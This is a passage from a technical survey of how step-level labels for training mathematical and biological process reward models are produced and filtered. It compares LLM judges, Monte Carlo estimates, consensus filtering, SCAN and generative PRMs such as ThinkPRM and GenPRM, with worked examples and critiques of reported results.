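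The student, called Universal-PRM-7B, averaged 74.3 on ProcessBench, compared with 73.5 for the best earlier PRM of its size. Tan and colleagues also built UniversalBench, a test of 1,849 solutions in which human experts labelled every step, including those after the first error. Their student scored 74.5 on UniversalBench, compared with 68.5 for the next-best model. This gain was larger than the one on ProcessBench, but UniversalBench splits shorter solutions into steps the same way as the student's training data and rewards labelling whole solutions, which the student had learned to do. The student scored slightly lower than older PRMs on the long solutions to AIME and International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

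When Tan and colleagues tested the parts of their labelling method separately, the individual prompts had similar overall accuracy but did well on different kinds of problem. Combining their answers into a yes-or-no vote helped only a little, while averaging them into soft labels worked better. The majority vote within each prompt had apparently already removed most of the random variation, so the extra value came from recording disagreement between prompts. A developer who plans to round the labels to 0 or 1 may therefore gain little from using three prompts instead of one.

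### Giving the model the reference answer

The AURORA prompts also contain the correct answer to the problem. Tan and colleagues show this answer to the PRM too, in a random half of its training examples. They call this reverse verification, because the PRM can work backwards from the known answer when it judges a step. Leaving the answer out of the other half teaches the PRM to manage without it. In their tests, the PRM worked well without the answer and better with it. Showing the answer is useful in reinforcement learning, where the developer usually knows it, but can't help someone choosing between solutions to an unsolved problem. The tests compared the PRM with and without the answer, so they don't establish that including the answer in the labelling prompts improved the labels.

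Giving the labelling model a reference answer should improve its labels somewhat. If a solution's final answer is wrong, the solution almost certainly contains an error for the model to find. Human annotators benefit from references too. The ProcessBench annotators hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, which made them slower and less accurate, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions but still told them to verify every step.

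A labelling model that treats a matching answer as proof of sound reasoning would approve solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. This would do little harm on grade-school problems, where such solutions are rare. But in ProcessBench they make up nearly a third of the right-answer solutions from OlympiadBench and just over half of those from Omni-MATH.

The wording of the prompt can encourage this. The AURORA prompts say that a solution counts as correct if the reasoning is sound and the final answer matches. This criterion is reasonable, but a model could easily check only the final answer. The prompts also have a slot for a full reference solution, which creates a risk that the model will mark down a valid solution that uses a different method. An explicit instruction to accept other approaches guards against that.

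A direct test would be to have the same model label flawed solutions that have correct final answers, both with and without the reference. If it misses more errors with the reference, the reference is making its labelling worse. The audit sample already contains suitable solutions, so the test would be easy to run.

It is safer to leave the reference answer out of the prompt and use it afterwards to check the labels. If the labelling model approves every step of a solution whose final answer is wrong, the program rejects the label or queries the model again. This catches many missed errors without biasing the model towards approving flawed steps. It can't detect missed errors in solutions with correct final answers, but it doesn't make them harder to catch. Very occasionally the reference answer is wrong, so problems with repeated rejections are worth checking.

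### Solutions that correct themselves

Stopping the labelling at the first error suits short solutions, where later steps usually build on the mistake. But a reasoning model often makes a mistake and corrects it later. If labelling stops at the mistake, the student's training data will not include the correction.

*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He et al., 2025) tested three existing PRMs on two sets of solutions with correct final answers. One set had no errors, and the other had errors that the solutions later corrected. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in recognising solutions as correct fell from 98% on the first set to 88% on the second. Skywork-PRM-7B fell from 93% to 59%, and Math-Shepherd's PRM from 79% to 27%. Some of this drop is a matter of definition, because a PRM trained to find first errors is right to flag a solution that contains one, even if the solution later corrects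 it. But this makes such a PRM a poor guide for choosing between long solutions.

Yang, He and colleagues added two rules to the labelling prompt:

- **Error propagation:** a step that builds on an earlier error, without correcting it or trying a new approach, is wrong.
- **Error cessation:** a step that corrects an earlier error, or starts a new approach without errors, is correct.

Here is the shirt solution with two more steps, in which the solver notices the mistake:

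| Step | Label under the two rules | Label when stopping at the first error |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discount is 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Price is 60 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Tax is 10% of 80, or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Total is 68 | 0 | none |
| 5. Wait, the tax applies to 60, so it is 6 | 1 | none |
| 6. Total is 66 | 1 | none |

The first zero is in the same place under both conventions. A developer with the full labels can therefore cut them down to first-error labels later, but cannot do the reverse.

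The paper's example is an 11-step solution about runners' average speeds, labelled by OpenAI's o1. Step 5 gives 4 ÷ 2.5 as 0.625 instead of 1.6, and steps 6 and 7 use that figure to rank the runners. Step 8 rechecks the calculations but misses the mistake, which step 9 finds. Steps 1 to 4 are labelled 1, steps 5 to 8 are labelled 0, and steps 9 to 11 are labelled 1. Step 8 gets a 0 because it doesn't correct anything. Step 6 also gets a 0, although it calculates three other runners' speeds correctly before ranking them. With shorter steps, those correct calculations could have been labelled separately from the incorrect ranking.

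The same prompt includes the reference answer and a third rule, under which the final step is correct if its answer matches the reference and wrong if it doesn't. This explicitly instructs the model to ignore how the last step reached its answer. If a solution reached the reference answer through two mistakes that cancel out, its final step would still be labelled 1.

To check the labels, Yang, He and colleagues had people with bachelor's or graduate degrees review the models' verdicts and explanations. A label counted as accurate only if both were reasonable. o1's labels were accurate 96.3% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 72.6% and GPT-4o's 66.8%. Reading the explanations may have persuaded the reviewers to accept some wrong verdicts. The figures also cover all the steps together, so o1 could have missed many errors in the small group of flawed solutions with right answers and still scored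 96.3%.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on 1.7 million labelled samples. It had an F1 of 82.8 on their test of individual steps, compared with 76.8 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. This F1 combines precision and recall over steps, so it can't be compared with ProcessBench scores. The older PRM tended to approve wrong steps, and the new one was more balanced. But they used o1 to help label both the test and the training data, so a PRM that had learned o1's mistakes might be marked correct for repeating them.

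Best-of-N results don't have that weakness, because they depend only on final answers. Choosing from 64 solutions, the new PRM reached 81.6% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 77.8% for the best existing PRM. The two tied on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. In these tests, a solution's score was the PRM's score for its last step. Multiplying all the step scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, would have penalised every solution with a mistake that was later fixed.

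Most of the improvement may come from having more labels. Yang, He and colleagues retrained the PRM on the same solutions with everything after the first error removed. They trained a third version on truncated solutions, with enough extra truncated solutions to match the original number of labelled steps. The table gives the accuracy of best-of-N selection on the MATH problems.

| Solutions to choose from | Labels on all steps | Truncated | Truncated, with extra solutions |
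|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 78.6% | 76.4% | 77.0% |
| 16 | 77.6% | 77.4% | 78.8% |
| 32 | 78.6% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| 64 | 79.2% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Full labels beat truncated ones every time, by 0.2 to 2.2 points. When the truncated version had as many labelled steps, however, it did as well or slightly better with 16 or more solutions, except on AIME 2024, where full labels stayed ahead by one or two problems. The two rules are therefore a good way to get more labelled steps from each long solution, but there is little evidence that recoveries help the student in any other way.

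Later steps can also be useful because long solutions that fail evidently contain a lot of good reasoning. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 19,000 long solutions that all had wrong final answers. The model solved 41.7% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 10.0% for the standard Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 52.8% after training on the same number of solutions with right answers. The team, which overlaps with the one behind the two rules, then identified the good steps in failed solutions so that reinforcement learning would not penalise them along with the bad ones. They counted a step as good only if Claude 3.7 Sonnet and an existing PRM both approved it, which worked better than using either judge alone.

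## Combining the labelling model's verdicts with Monte Carlo estimates

A labelling model and an MC estimate can both be wrong about a step, but usually for different reasons. A developer who has both can keep only the labels on which they agree, or use one to correct the other. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Zhang and colleagues first measured how well each type of label works alone.

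### Two sets of labels for the same solutions

The researchers labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once with MC estimation and once by having Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct check the steps. For the MC set, models from the Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct series wrote eight completions from each step, and the researchers used hard labels. They trained one student on each set and compared both with students trained on two public datasets, the human-labelled PRM800K and the MC-labelled Math-Shepherd. The table gives each student's F1 on each part of ProcessBench, from the easiest problems to the hardest.

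| Training labels | Samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| MC | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Labelling model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The student trained on the 860,000 MC labels was the best on grade-school problems but very poor on olympiad problems. On OlympiadBench, it passed only 41.3% of the correct solutions, while the student trained on the labelling model's verdicts passed 97.1%. The completing models had probably failed so often on hard problems, even from correct steps, that the MC-trained student learned to predict errors on such problems. It also located only 12.7% of the real errors, about half as many as the other student.

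The Math-Shepherd student erred in the opposite direction, passing 93.8% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions but locating only 7.4% of the errors. Its training problems came from GSM8K and MATH, so few of them were hard enough for completions to keep failing. The bias of MC labels therefore depends on how hard the problems are for the model that writes the completions, so a developer can't correct it by subtracting a fixed amount.

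Training on the human labels gave the best results on the two harder sets, even though the labels covered only MATH problems and there were less than a third as many samples. This comparison is less controlled than the one between MC labels and the labelling model's labels, because the solutions differ as well as the labels.

### Consensus filtering

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two sets of labels with a rule they call consensus filtering. It works like this for each solution:

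1. Sample eight completions from each step. Record the first step from which none reaches the known answer, or "none" if every step has at least one success.
2. Ask the labelling model for the first wrong step, or "none" if it finds no error.
3. If the two records match, keep the solution. Label the steps before the error 1 and the error itself 0, or label every step 1 if both records are "none".
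4. If they differ, discard the solution.

In the shirt solution, two of the eight completions correct the tax error in step 3, so the Monte Carlo estimate places the first error at step 4. A good labelling model places it at step 3. Because the two disagree, the filter discards the solution, even though the labelling model is right. If each completion has a 25% chance of correcting the tax error, all eight fail to do so about 10% of the time (0.75⁸), and the filter would keep this solution only in those cases.

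The filter kept about 350,000 of the 860,000 solutions, or roughly 40%. The student trained on them had an F1 of 46.3, compared with 46.5 for one trained on all of the labelling model's verdicts and 40.1 for one trained on all of the Monte Carlo labels.

Matching the labelling model's result with 40% of the data saves training time, but the developer still has to label all 860,000 solutions by both methods to find out which ones to keep. The experiment also lacks an obvious control, a student trained on a random 40% of the labelling model's verdicts. If that student had also scored about 46, filtering for agreement with the MC labels would have added nothing.

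A larger run by Zhang and colleagues gave a much better result. The filter cut their 3 million MC-labelled solutions to 1.5 million, and training on the filtered set raised the student's F1 on ProcessBench from 40.2 to 66.5, above the labelling model's own 61.2. That would be surprising if the student had only copied the labelling model's verdicts. But the MC estimates also use the known answers, which the labelling model never sees, so labels on which the two agree can be more reliable than the labelling model's verdicts alone.

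It is unclear why the filter helped so much more here. The larger set had over four times as many solutions after filtering, and the type of solution may also have differed, because the researchers' main MC pipeline included some from the newer Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct models. The large gain over MC labels is well supported. However, the researchers don't report results for a student trained on the labelling model's verdicts alone for all 3 million solutions, so there is little evidence of a gain over those verdicts.

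### Hard labels, soft labels and stricter thresholds

The 66.5 came from hard labels. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the MC fractions instead, the score was much lower:

| Training set | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million, unfiltered | 40.2 | 40.2 |
| 1.5 million, after consensus filtering | 66.5 | 49.3 |

They suggest that noise hid the difference before filtering. The filter also improves hard labels more directly, because it confirms that the steps before the error are correct, which is what a hard label records. A soft label for a sound step in a difficult problem can still be as low as 0.25 if two of eight completions succeed.

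A PRM that learned these fractions perfectly would score that step 0.25, so the usual cut-off of 0.5 would flag it as the first error. A lower cut-off might recover some of the 17 points. The training objectives also differed: cross-entropy for hard labels and squared error for soft ones. These findings are compatible with the good results Tan and colleagues had with soft labels, because their fractions recorded disagreement between prompts about the step itself.

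The researchers also used unfiltered labels when they tested stricter success thresholds, which made their PRMs worse. On the 3 million solutions, F1 fell from 40.2 when one successful completion out of eight was enough to 29.5 when all eight had to succeed, so they used the most lenient threshold in all their other experiments.

That leaves open whether the lenient rule is also best for consensus filtering. If a stricter rule marked a sound step as wrong, the labelling model's verdict would usually differ, and the filter would remove the solution instead of adding it to the training data with a bad label. If a step needed more than two successes out of eight to count as correct, the first error in the MC record for the shirt solution would move to step 3, and the filter would keep the solution with the right label. But the filter would also discard more sound solutions to hard problems.

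### When agreement makes a label more reliable

Agreement between the labelling model and the Monte Carlo estimate is evidence that a label is right, because the two must agree when both are right but can disagree when both are wrong. This evidence is weaker if they make the same mistakes.

Suppose the labelling model locates the error in a flawed solution with probability $a$, and the MC estimate does so with probability $b$. When either is wrong, it gives one of $k$ wrong answers with equal probability, counting "none" as one of them. If the two make their mistakes independently, the chance that an agreed location is right is:

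$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{agree})=\frac{ab}{ab+(1-a)(1-b)/k}$$

With invented values of $a = 0.7$, $b = 0.5$ and $k = 5$, both sources are right on 35% of the solutions, and they agree on the same wrong answer on 3% (0.3 × 0.5 ÷ 5). The filter therefore keeps 38% of the solutions, and 92% of the kept labels are right, compared with 70% for the labelling model alone, even though the second source is right only half the time.

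The improvement shrinks as the labelling model gets better. With $a = 0.95$ and the other values unchanged, requiring agreement raises the accuracy from 95% to 99% but discards 52% of the solutions. A developer with such an accurate labelling model might reasonably prefer to keep the data.

The sources may also fail together. Suppose that some share of the solutions misleads both into the same wrong answer, that their mistakes are independent on the rest, and that their overall accuracies stay at 70% and 50%:

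| Solutions that mislead both sources | Share kept | Kept labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 92% |
| 10% | 51% | 77% |
| 20% | 65% | 68% |

In the last row, the agreed labels are slightly worse than the labelling model's unfiltered verdicts. The filter also keeps more of the data in that row than in the others, so a high rate of agreement does not prove that the labels are good. A developer has to check a sample of the agreed labels by hand.

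Zhang and colleagues used Qwen models to write the solutions, complete them and judge them, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Checking completions against the known answer gives some protection. If the completing and labelling models have learned the same falsehood, completions that rely on it will usually miss the right answer, and the MC estimate will register a failure that the labelling model misses. The check doesn't help when flawed reasoning happens to reach the right answer.

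### What the filter throws away

The discarded solutions are not a random sample. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) computed MC labels for the ProcessBench solutions and compared them with the human labels. With eight completions per step, 51.8% of the MC labels were wrong when Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote the completions, and 56.2% were wrong when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did. A labelling model that was always right would therefore disagree with more than half of these MC labels.

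To see where the labelling mistakes occur, they had each completing model solve every problem 16 times from the beginning. They call the share of correct answers the model's self-confidence on that problem, although it measures success, not belief. When self-confidence was low, the MC labels tended to put the error too early, because the model failed even when continuing from correct steps. Labels from the Qwen model also put errors too late, mostly on problems it could solve easily, because it corrected the mistakes in the steps it was given. These late labels were usually close to the true error, as in the shirt solution.

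Consensus filtering therefore tends to discard sound solutions to hard problems and flawed solutions whose mistakes are easy to repair. The errors it keeps are mostly ones the completing model cannot recover from. A student also needs to recognise recoverable errors, since a step is wrong even if a capable model could fix it.

Flawed solutions with right answers are affected most. Zhang and colleagues' annotators examined solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct that ended in the right answer and found reasoning errors in 5.1% of those for GSM8K, 11.9% for MATH, 27.4% for OlympiadBench and 43.4% for Omni-MATH. Since these flawed solutions reached the right answer despite a faulty step, some completions from that step will probably reach it too, and the Monte Carlo record will then be "none", meaning no error was found.

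Suppose 100 solutions to hard problems all reach the right answer, but 40 contain an error. The labelling model detects half of these errors and approves all 60 sound solutions, while the MC record is "none" for all 100. The filter discards the 20 flawed solutions that the labelling model detects. It keeps the 60 sound solutions and the 20 flawed ones that the model does not detect, and labels all their steps correct. Of the examples labelled error-free, 25% are therefore flawed, compared with 40% under the MC labels alone and also 25% under the labelling model's verdicts alone. The filter has also removed every example with a labelled error in a solution that reaches the right answer.

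Real data is less extreme, because completions from a faulty step do sometimes fail. The released Qwen PRM still found about half of such errors in ProcessBench. Even so, if the final answer is right and only the labelling model reports an error, it would make sense for the developer to send the solution to a stronger model or a person instead of discarding it.

### Correcting the MC labels instead

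The filter discards the shirt solution because two completions corrected the tax. A labelling model could read those completions and exclude them from the count of successes. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for this. For each completion that reaches the right answer, the model checks whether a later step explicitly revises or rejects the step being tested. If so, the completion counts as a failure for the tested step.

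The method reduces the shirt solution's successes from two out of eight to none, so step 3 gets the right label. The judge's task is also easier than checking the mathematics, because the judge only has to detect that a completion contradicts an earlier step. It could still miss a completion that uses the right tax without mentioning the old one.

Xie and colleagues checked the corrected labels against human labels from the PRM800K test set. Correction raised the accuracy of the step labels from 66.5% to 69.3% with completions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and from 61.0% to 68.2% with completions by the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Replacing the judge with a 14-billion-parameter model usually improved accuracy a little further, but roughly three in ten labels were still wrong.

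Some of the remaining noise comes from completions that fail even though they start from sound steps. The judge can't correct this noise, because a failed completion doesn't show which step was at fault, so the researchers use the student. After a first round of training, they compare its score for each step with the step's label. If the two differ by more than a threshold, they replace the label with the score, and then they train again. They do this three times, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. For example, if a sound step labelled 0 gets a score of 0.8, its label becomes 0.8 for the next round.

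On 128,000 solutions, the student's ProcessBench F1 was 30.4 with plain MC labels, 44.3 with the judge's corrections and 57.4 after the three rounds of relabelling. The accuracies reported for the middle student imply an average of about 47, so the judge's corrections may account for somewhat more of the gain. In one of the paper's examples, a solution wrongly treats 481 (13 × 37) as prime. The student trained on plain MC labels gave that step 88.9 out of 100, the middle student gave it 42.6 and the last one gave it 35.8.

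Relabelling is risky because a student that is confidently wrong can overwrite a correct label with its own mistake. Xie and colleagues argue that little noise remains after the judge's corrections, so when the student strongly disagrees with a label, the label is probably wrong. That is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of about 69%. The improvement on ProcessBench shows that the procedure helped overall in this case, but a developer should check some of the overwritten labels before relying on it elsewhere.

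Ding and colleagues' method, SCAN, uses the completing model's self-confidence instead of a judge to decide which MC labels to trust. The model attempts each problem 64 or 128 times, and SCAN drops problems that the model rarely solves. For the remaining problems, SCAN treats solutions with right answers as fully correct and applies MC labelling only to solutions with wrong answers.

SCAN also softens the labels near the supposed error, because the true error is often a step or two earlier. Let $c_t$ be the share of completions from step $t$ that succeed, and $s$ the model's self-confidence on the problem. Steps up to two places before the first complete failure get this label, and earlier steps get a 1:

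$$\hat y_t=\min\left(\frac{c_t}{s},\,1\right)$$

Dividing by $s$ allows for the model's general failure rate. If the model solves the shirt problem in 90% of its attempts, a success rate of 0.875 from step 2 is almost as high as can be expected, and the step's label is 0.875 ÷ 0.9, or 0.97. The faulty step 3 gets 0.25 ÷ 0.9, or 0.28. The table compares the labels each method would give the shirt solution, assuming that the judges make no mistakes.

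| Method | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC hard labels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Labelling model | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| Consensus filtering | discarded | discarded | discarded | discarded |
| Xie and colleagues, before relabelling | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| SCAN | 1 | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0 |

On ProcessBench, SCAN reduced the share of wrong labels from 51.8% to 29.4% for the Qwen model and from 56.2% to 19.1% for the Llama model. Some of this reduction comes from dropping the problems with the worst labels. The gain is probably smaller for the stronger Qwen model because many of its mistakes are late labels on easy problems, which the selection keeps.

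A student trained on 101,000 samples labelled by a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 56.8, about the same as the 56.5 for human labels. Adding 97,000 samples from two other small models raised the score to 59.1, which is impressive for labels made without a strong judge. But the student still rejected many correct solutions, as is usual with Monte Carlo training, and passed only 47.8% of the correct ones in OlympiadBench. In a small check of 60 errors, it caught 15 of 20 calculation errors but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 misunderstandings of a concept or formula.

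SCAN can be combined with consensus filtering. Ding and colleagues used QwQ-32B as the labelling model and trained on 100,000 samples each time. With filtering, the student scored 60.8 on SCAN's labels and 52.5 on ordinary MC labels, so better MC labels help even when a capable reasoning model checks them. The student trained on SCAN's labels without filtering scored 56.8, which was also higher than the score with filtered ordinary labels.

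The comparison with Duan and colleagues is more awkward. They used QwQ-32B's verdicts alone on a collection of similar size and reached about 67. Their problems, solutions and training differed, so the six-point gap can't be attributed to the filter, but it is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which a second source adds little when the labelling model is already accurate. The developer would need to train on the same solutions with and without the filter to measure its effect.

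### Several judges for biological reasoning

Outside mathematics, the labelling model may know too little to be trusted alone, and there may be no human step labels to test it against. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) deals with both problems in biology. The questions are about how suppressing one gene in a type of human cell changes the activity of another. Experiments provide the answers, but nobody has labelled the reasoning steps.

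Qwen3-4B wrote 351,000 solutions, and each step was labelled by majority vote, combining verdicts from Qwen3-32B with Monte Carlo estimates. Qwen3-32B judged each step under three prompts, all of which included the correct final answer. One prompt added background facts about the genes, another added those facts and similar worked examples, and the third added neither. The Monte Carlo estimates used three Qwen3 models of different sizes and counted a step as correct if its success rate exceeded one half.

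They then estimated how far to trust each label, using two measures. Self-consensus is one minus the variance of the votes. With six votes, it is 1 when they are unanimous, 0.86 when one dissents and 0.75 when they split evenly. Neighbourhood consensus is the average self-consensus of the 20 steps most similar in meaning, which in some versions must also concern similar genes. A high average means that the sources usually agree on the label for each of these steps, though the label may differ from step to step.

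Steps fall into four groups, depending on whether each of the two measures is high or low. Chan and colleagues chose solutions so that each group supplied about a quarter of the steps. Unlike consensus filtering, this approach aims for a mix in which the sources disagree on half the steps. Chan and colleagues reason that steps on which the sources agree are often trivial and teach the student little on their own.

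In the test, each student chose among eight answers to questions about a cell type absent from the students' training data. The F1 here measures the chosen answers, so it can't be compared with ProcessBench scores.

| Training data | F1 on the unseen cell type |
|---|---|
| All 351,000 solutions, labels from one judge prompt | 62.0 |
| All 351,000 solutions, majority labels | 64.0 |
| 100,000 selected solutions, majority labels | about 64.5 |
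| All solutions, only steps high on both measures | about 64 |

A majority vote over the answers, with no PRM, scored 55.6. Most of the improvement therefore came from using a PRM at all, and combining several sources added two points. Selection made it possible to train on less than a third of the solutions without lowering the score, but the extra half point is too small to show that selected data is better. The run in the last row used about 62% of the step labels.

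The benefit of selection also varied with the task. When a different model wrote the answers, the student trained on all the data scored 70.6, while students trained on two versions of the selection scored 68.4 and 69.7. On a separate set of questions linking genetic variants to disease, the student trained on selected data scored about 89. The full-data student scored 87.4, no better than taking the answer model's first choice.

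The votes in self-consensus may also be less independent than they appear. Three come from Qwen3-32B, and the rest from smaller models in the same family. If these models share a mistaken belief about a gene, they may agree unanimously on a wrong label. The reported tests score only final answers, so they can't show whether this happens. Having biologists label a few hundred steps would show whether high-consensus labels are more accurate.

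## Training on the labelling model's written reasoning

A labelling model usually writes out its check before giving a verdict, and most of the methods described so far discard that text once a program has extracted the labels. A developer can instead train the student on both the check and the verdict, which produces a generative PRM.

### Copying verdicts and copying reasoning

For the shirt solution, a discriminative student is given a label marking the tax step as wrong, but no explanation. It has to infer from many examples what wrong steps have in common, and it may learn a superficial feature, such as awkward phrasing. A generative student is also trained on the labelling model's explanation of the error.

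The generative student learns by predicting each token of the chain from the text before it. If $x$ is the problem and its solution, and $v_1,\dots,v_T$ are the tokens of the chain, training minimizes:

$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(v_t\mid x,v_1,\dots,v_{t-1})$$

Every token has equal weight in this sum. In Khalifa and colleagues' training set, a chain averages 1,037 tokens and contains about eight verdicts, so about 99% of the tokens are explanation. The student therefore learns the labelling model's habits, such as when it recalculates and when it accepts a claim without checking it, along with any false statements in the text. A discriminative student trains only on the verdicts, so it can learn wrong verdicts but not false explanations.

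A generative student takes much more computation and time to run than a discriminative PRM. Suppose a problem and its solution take up 600 tokens. A discriminative PRM processes them once and outputs all its scores. The trained 14-billion-parameter model of Khalifa and colleagues typically generated 1,000 to 5,000 tokens per check. With a check of 3,000 tokens, a generative PRM processes 3,600 tokens, six times as many. It also has to generate the check one token at a time, so the delay grows by more than the computation does. Choosing among 64 solutions would mean generating about 192,000 tokens.

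In return, the developer can use more compute to improve accuracy when it matters, by sampling several checks of the same solution and averaging their scores. This doesn't help with a discriminative PRM, which gives the same scores every time.

### ThinkPRM and its 1,000 chains

Khalifa and colleagues call their generative PRM ThinkPRM. They built it like this:

1. Take solutions from PRM800K and have QwQ-32B-Preview write four checks of each.
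2. Discard chains that are too long or lack a readable verdict on any step.
3. Discard chains in which any verdict differs from the human label for that step.
4. Stop at 1,000 chains and fine-tune a reasoning model on them.

The 1,000 chains contain 8,099 step verdicts, of which only 625 mark an error. Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on the chains took an hour and a half on a single A100 GPU.

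The table shows the effect on four base models. Three are R1-Distill-Qwen models, which DeepSeek trained on the reasoning of its larger model R1, and the fourth is QwQ-32B-Preview itself. Each score is the average over the OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH parts of ProcessBench.

| Base model | F1 before | F1 after | Unusable outputs before | Unusable outputs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.2 | 76.0 | 53% | 2% |
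| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45.3 | 73.7 | 20% | 1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 70.3 | 86.5 | 16% | 2% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 53.1 | 73.2 | 9% | 12% |

These scores aren't comparable with the usual ProcessBench F1. Random guessing averages 36 here, which would be impossible if a model had to name the first wrong step, so the scores apparently measure whether its yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution is right.

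The gains also depend on the prompt used for the untrained models. When the prompt asked for the first wrong step before the overall verdict, the untrained 14-billion-parameter model averaged 77.2 and QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 67.2. Compared with those scores, fine-tuning added about 9 points for the 14-billion-parameter model and 6 for QwQ-32B-Preview, instead of 16 and 20.

The students probably didn't learn much about finding errors from QwQ-32B-Preview. The 14-billion-parameter model was already better than QwQ-32B-Preview before training, and QwQ-32B-Preview improved after training on its own chains. A thousand examples probably taught these models to apply an ability they already had, by checking each step in order and then stopping. If so, the recipe would work much worse on a base model that can't already reason about mathematics.

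Khalifa and colleagues also trained a discriminative PRM from the same base model on all of PRM800K, about 712,000 step labels from 98,000 solutions. ThinkPRM scored up to 8 points higher on ProcessBench with about 1% of the labels. It scored 15 points higher than the discriminative PRM on 200 Omni-MATH solutions when prompted to recheck its work with phrases such as "Let's verify again".

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the discriminative PRM. The researchers used its score for the last step to score the whole solution. Because PRM800K's labels stop at the first error, the PRM's scores for the late steps of a flawed solution may be unreliable. Using its lowest step score would have been a better test.

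### Right verdicts for bad reasons

The third step of the recipe depends on human labels, so ThinkPRM doesn't show that a reasoning model can supply good training chains unaided, though it needs few labels. The figure of 8,000 leaves out the labels that the filter used to reject chains. When Khalifa and colleagues later ran the same procedure on all of PRM800K, they kept 65,000 chains. If they again sampled four per solution, about one chain in six passed. At that rate, 1,000 chains would require about 1,500 labelled solutions, or roughly 11,000 step labels, which is still very few.

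They tested the filter by replacing it with a looser one that ignores the step labels and keeps a chain if its last verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", is true of the solution's final answer. This left 128,000 chains. A 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on them was substantially worse at guiding a beam search than one trained on the 65,000 chains that matched the human step labels.

In the shirt solution, for example, a chain might call step 1 wrong and stop there. The looser filter would keep the chain because the final answer of 68 is wrong, and the student would learn from an argument that 25% of 80 isn't 20. The filter based on step labels would remove the chain.

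Even the stricter filter checks only the verdicts. A chain could reject the tax step because "tax should come before the discount", which is false, and still pass because the step is wrong for another reason. Approvals are even weaker evidence of sound reasoning, because a chain can pass by approving a correct step without checking it, and about 92% of the verdicts in the 1,000 chains are "correct". Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that spurious chains may remain. A developer could estimate how many by having people read a sample of the explanations, with separate counts for approvals and rejections.

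The trained model's output format also causes two weaknesses. Because its scores are based on the probabilities of the words "yes" and "no", they cluster near 0 and 1 and give little help in ranking two solutions that the model approves. Once the model has judged one step incorrect, it is also more likely to reject the steps that follow.

### GenPRM and relative progress

*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the human labels with MC estimates. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote solutions to the 7,500 MATH training problems, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct completed each solution 32 to 128 times from every step. Harder problems got more completions because a low success rate takes more samples to measure.

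They then converted the success rates into labels by relative progress estimation, which measures how much each step changes the chance of success. Let $c_t$ be the share of completions that reach the right answer from step $t$, and $c_0$ the share from the bare problem. The relative progress of step $t$ is:

$$P_t=\frac{c_t}{c_{t-1}}$$

A step counts as correct if $P_t$ is at least 0.8. Here is the calculation for the shirt solution, with the invented success rates from before and a 90% success rate on the bare problem:

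| Step | Success before the step | Success after it | Relative progress | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discount is 20 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.11 | correct |
| 2. Price is 60 | 1.00 | 0.875 | 0.875 | correct |
| 3. Tax is 8 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.29 | wrong |
| 4. Total is 68 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | wrong |

Unlike the ordinary hard label, relative progress rejects step 3, because the success rate drops sharply. It is also fairer to hard problems, since a sound step that leaves a 25% success rate unchanged has a relative progress of 1.

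A threshold of 1 is too strict because it would reject step 2 after a single unlucky completion. In the experiments, it gave a ProcessBench F1 of 72.3, compared with 75.2 for a threshold of 0.8 and 73.2 for ordinary hard labels. Even a threshold of 0.8 is unreliable when success rates are low. If 8 of 64 completions succeed before a step and 6 of 64 after it, the ratio is 0.75 and the step counts as wrong, although a difference of two could easily be chance. This may be why hard labels were slightly better than relative progress on OlympiadBench.

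QwQ-32B generates the written reasoning. For each step, it writes an analysis and then a short program to test the step. The researchers run the program and add its output to the text. If the output contradicts the analysis, QwQ-32B usually continues reasoning until the two agree. At the end, it gives the position of the first error, if there is one.

Consensus filtering between QwQ-32B's labels and those based on relative progress then kept about 49% of the data, or about 23,000 examples. The shirt solution would now be kept, because both labelling methods reject step 3.

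The base models were again R1-Distill-Qwen models. Zhao and colleagues report that, with a single check per solution, the students' average F1 was 57.3 at 1.5 billion parameters, 75.2 at 7 billion and 77.6 at 32 billion. These are ordinary ProcessBench scores, unlike those for ThinkPRM. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on only the verdicts from the same data scored 60.0. The one trained with the written reasoning scored 15 points higher, mostly because it found more errors.

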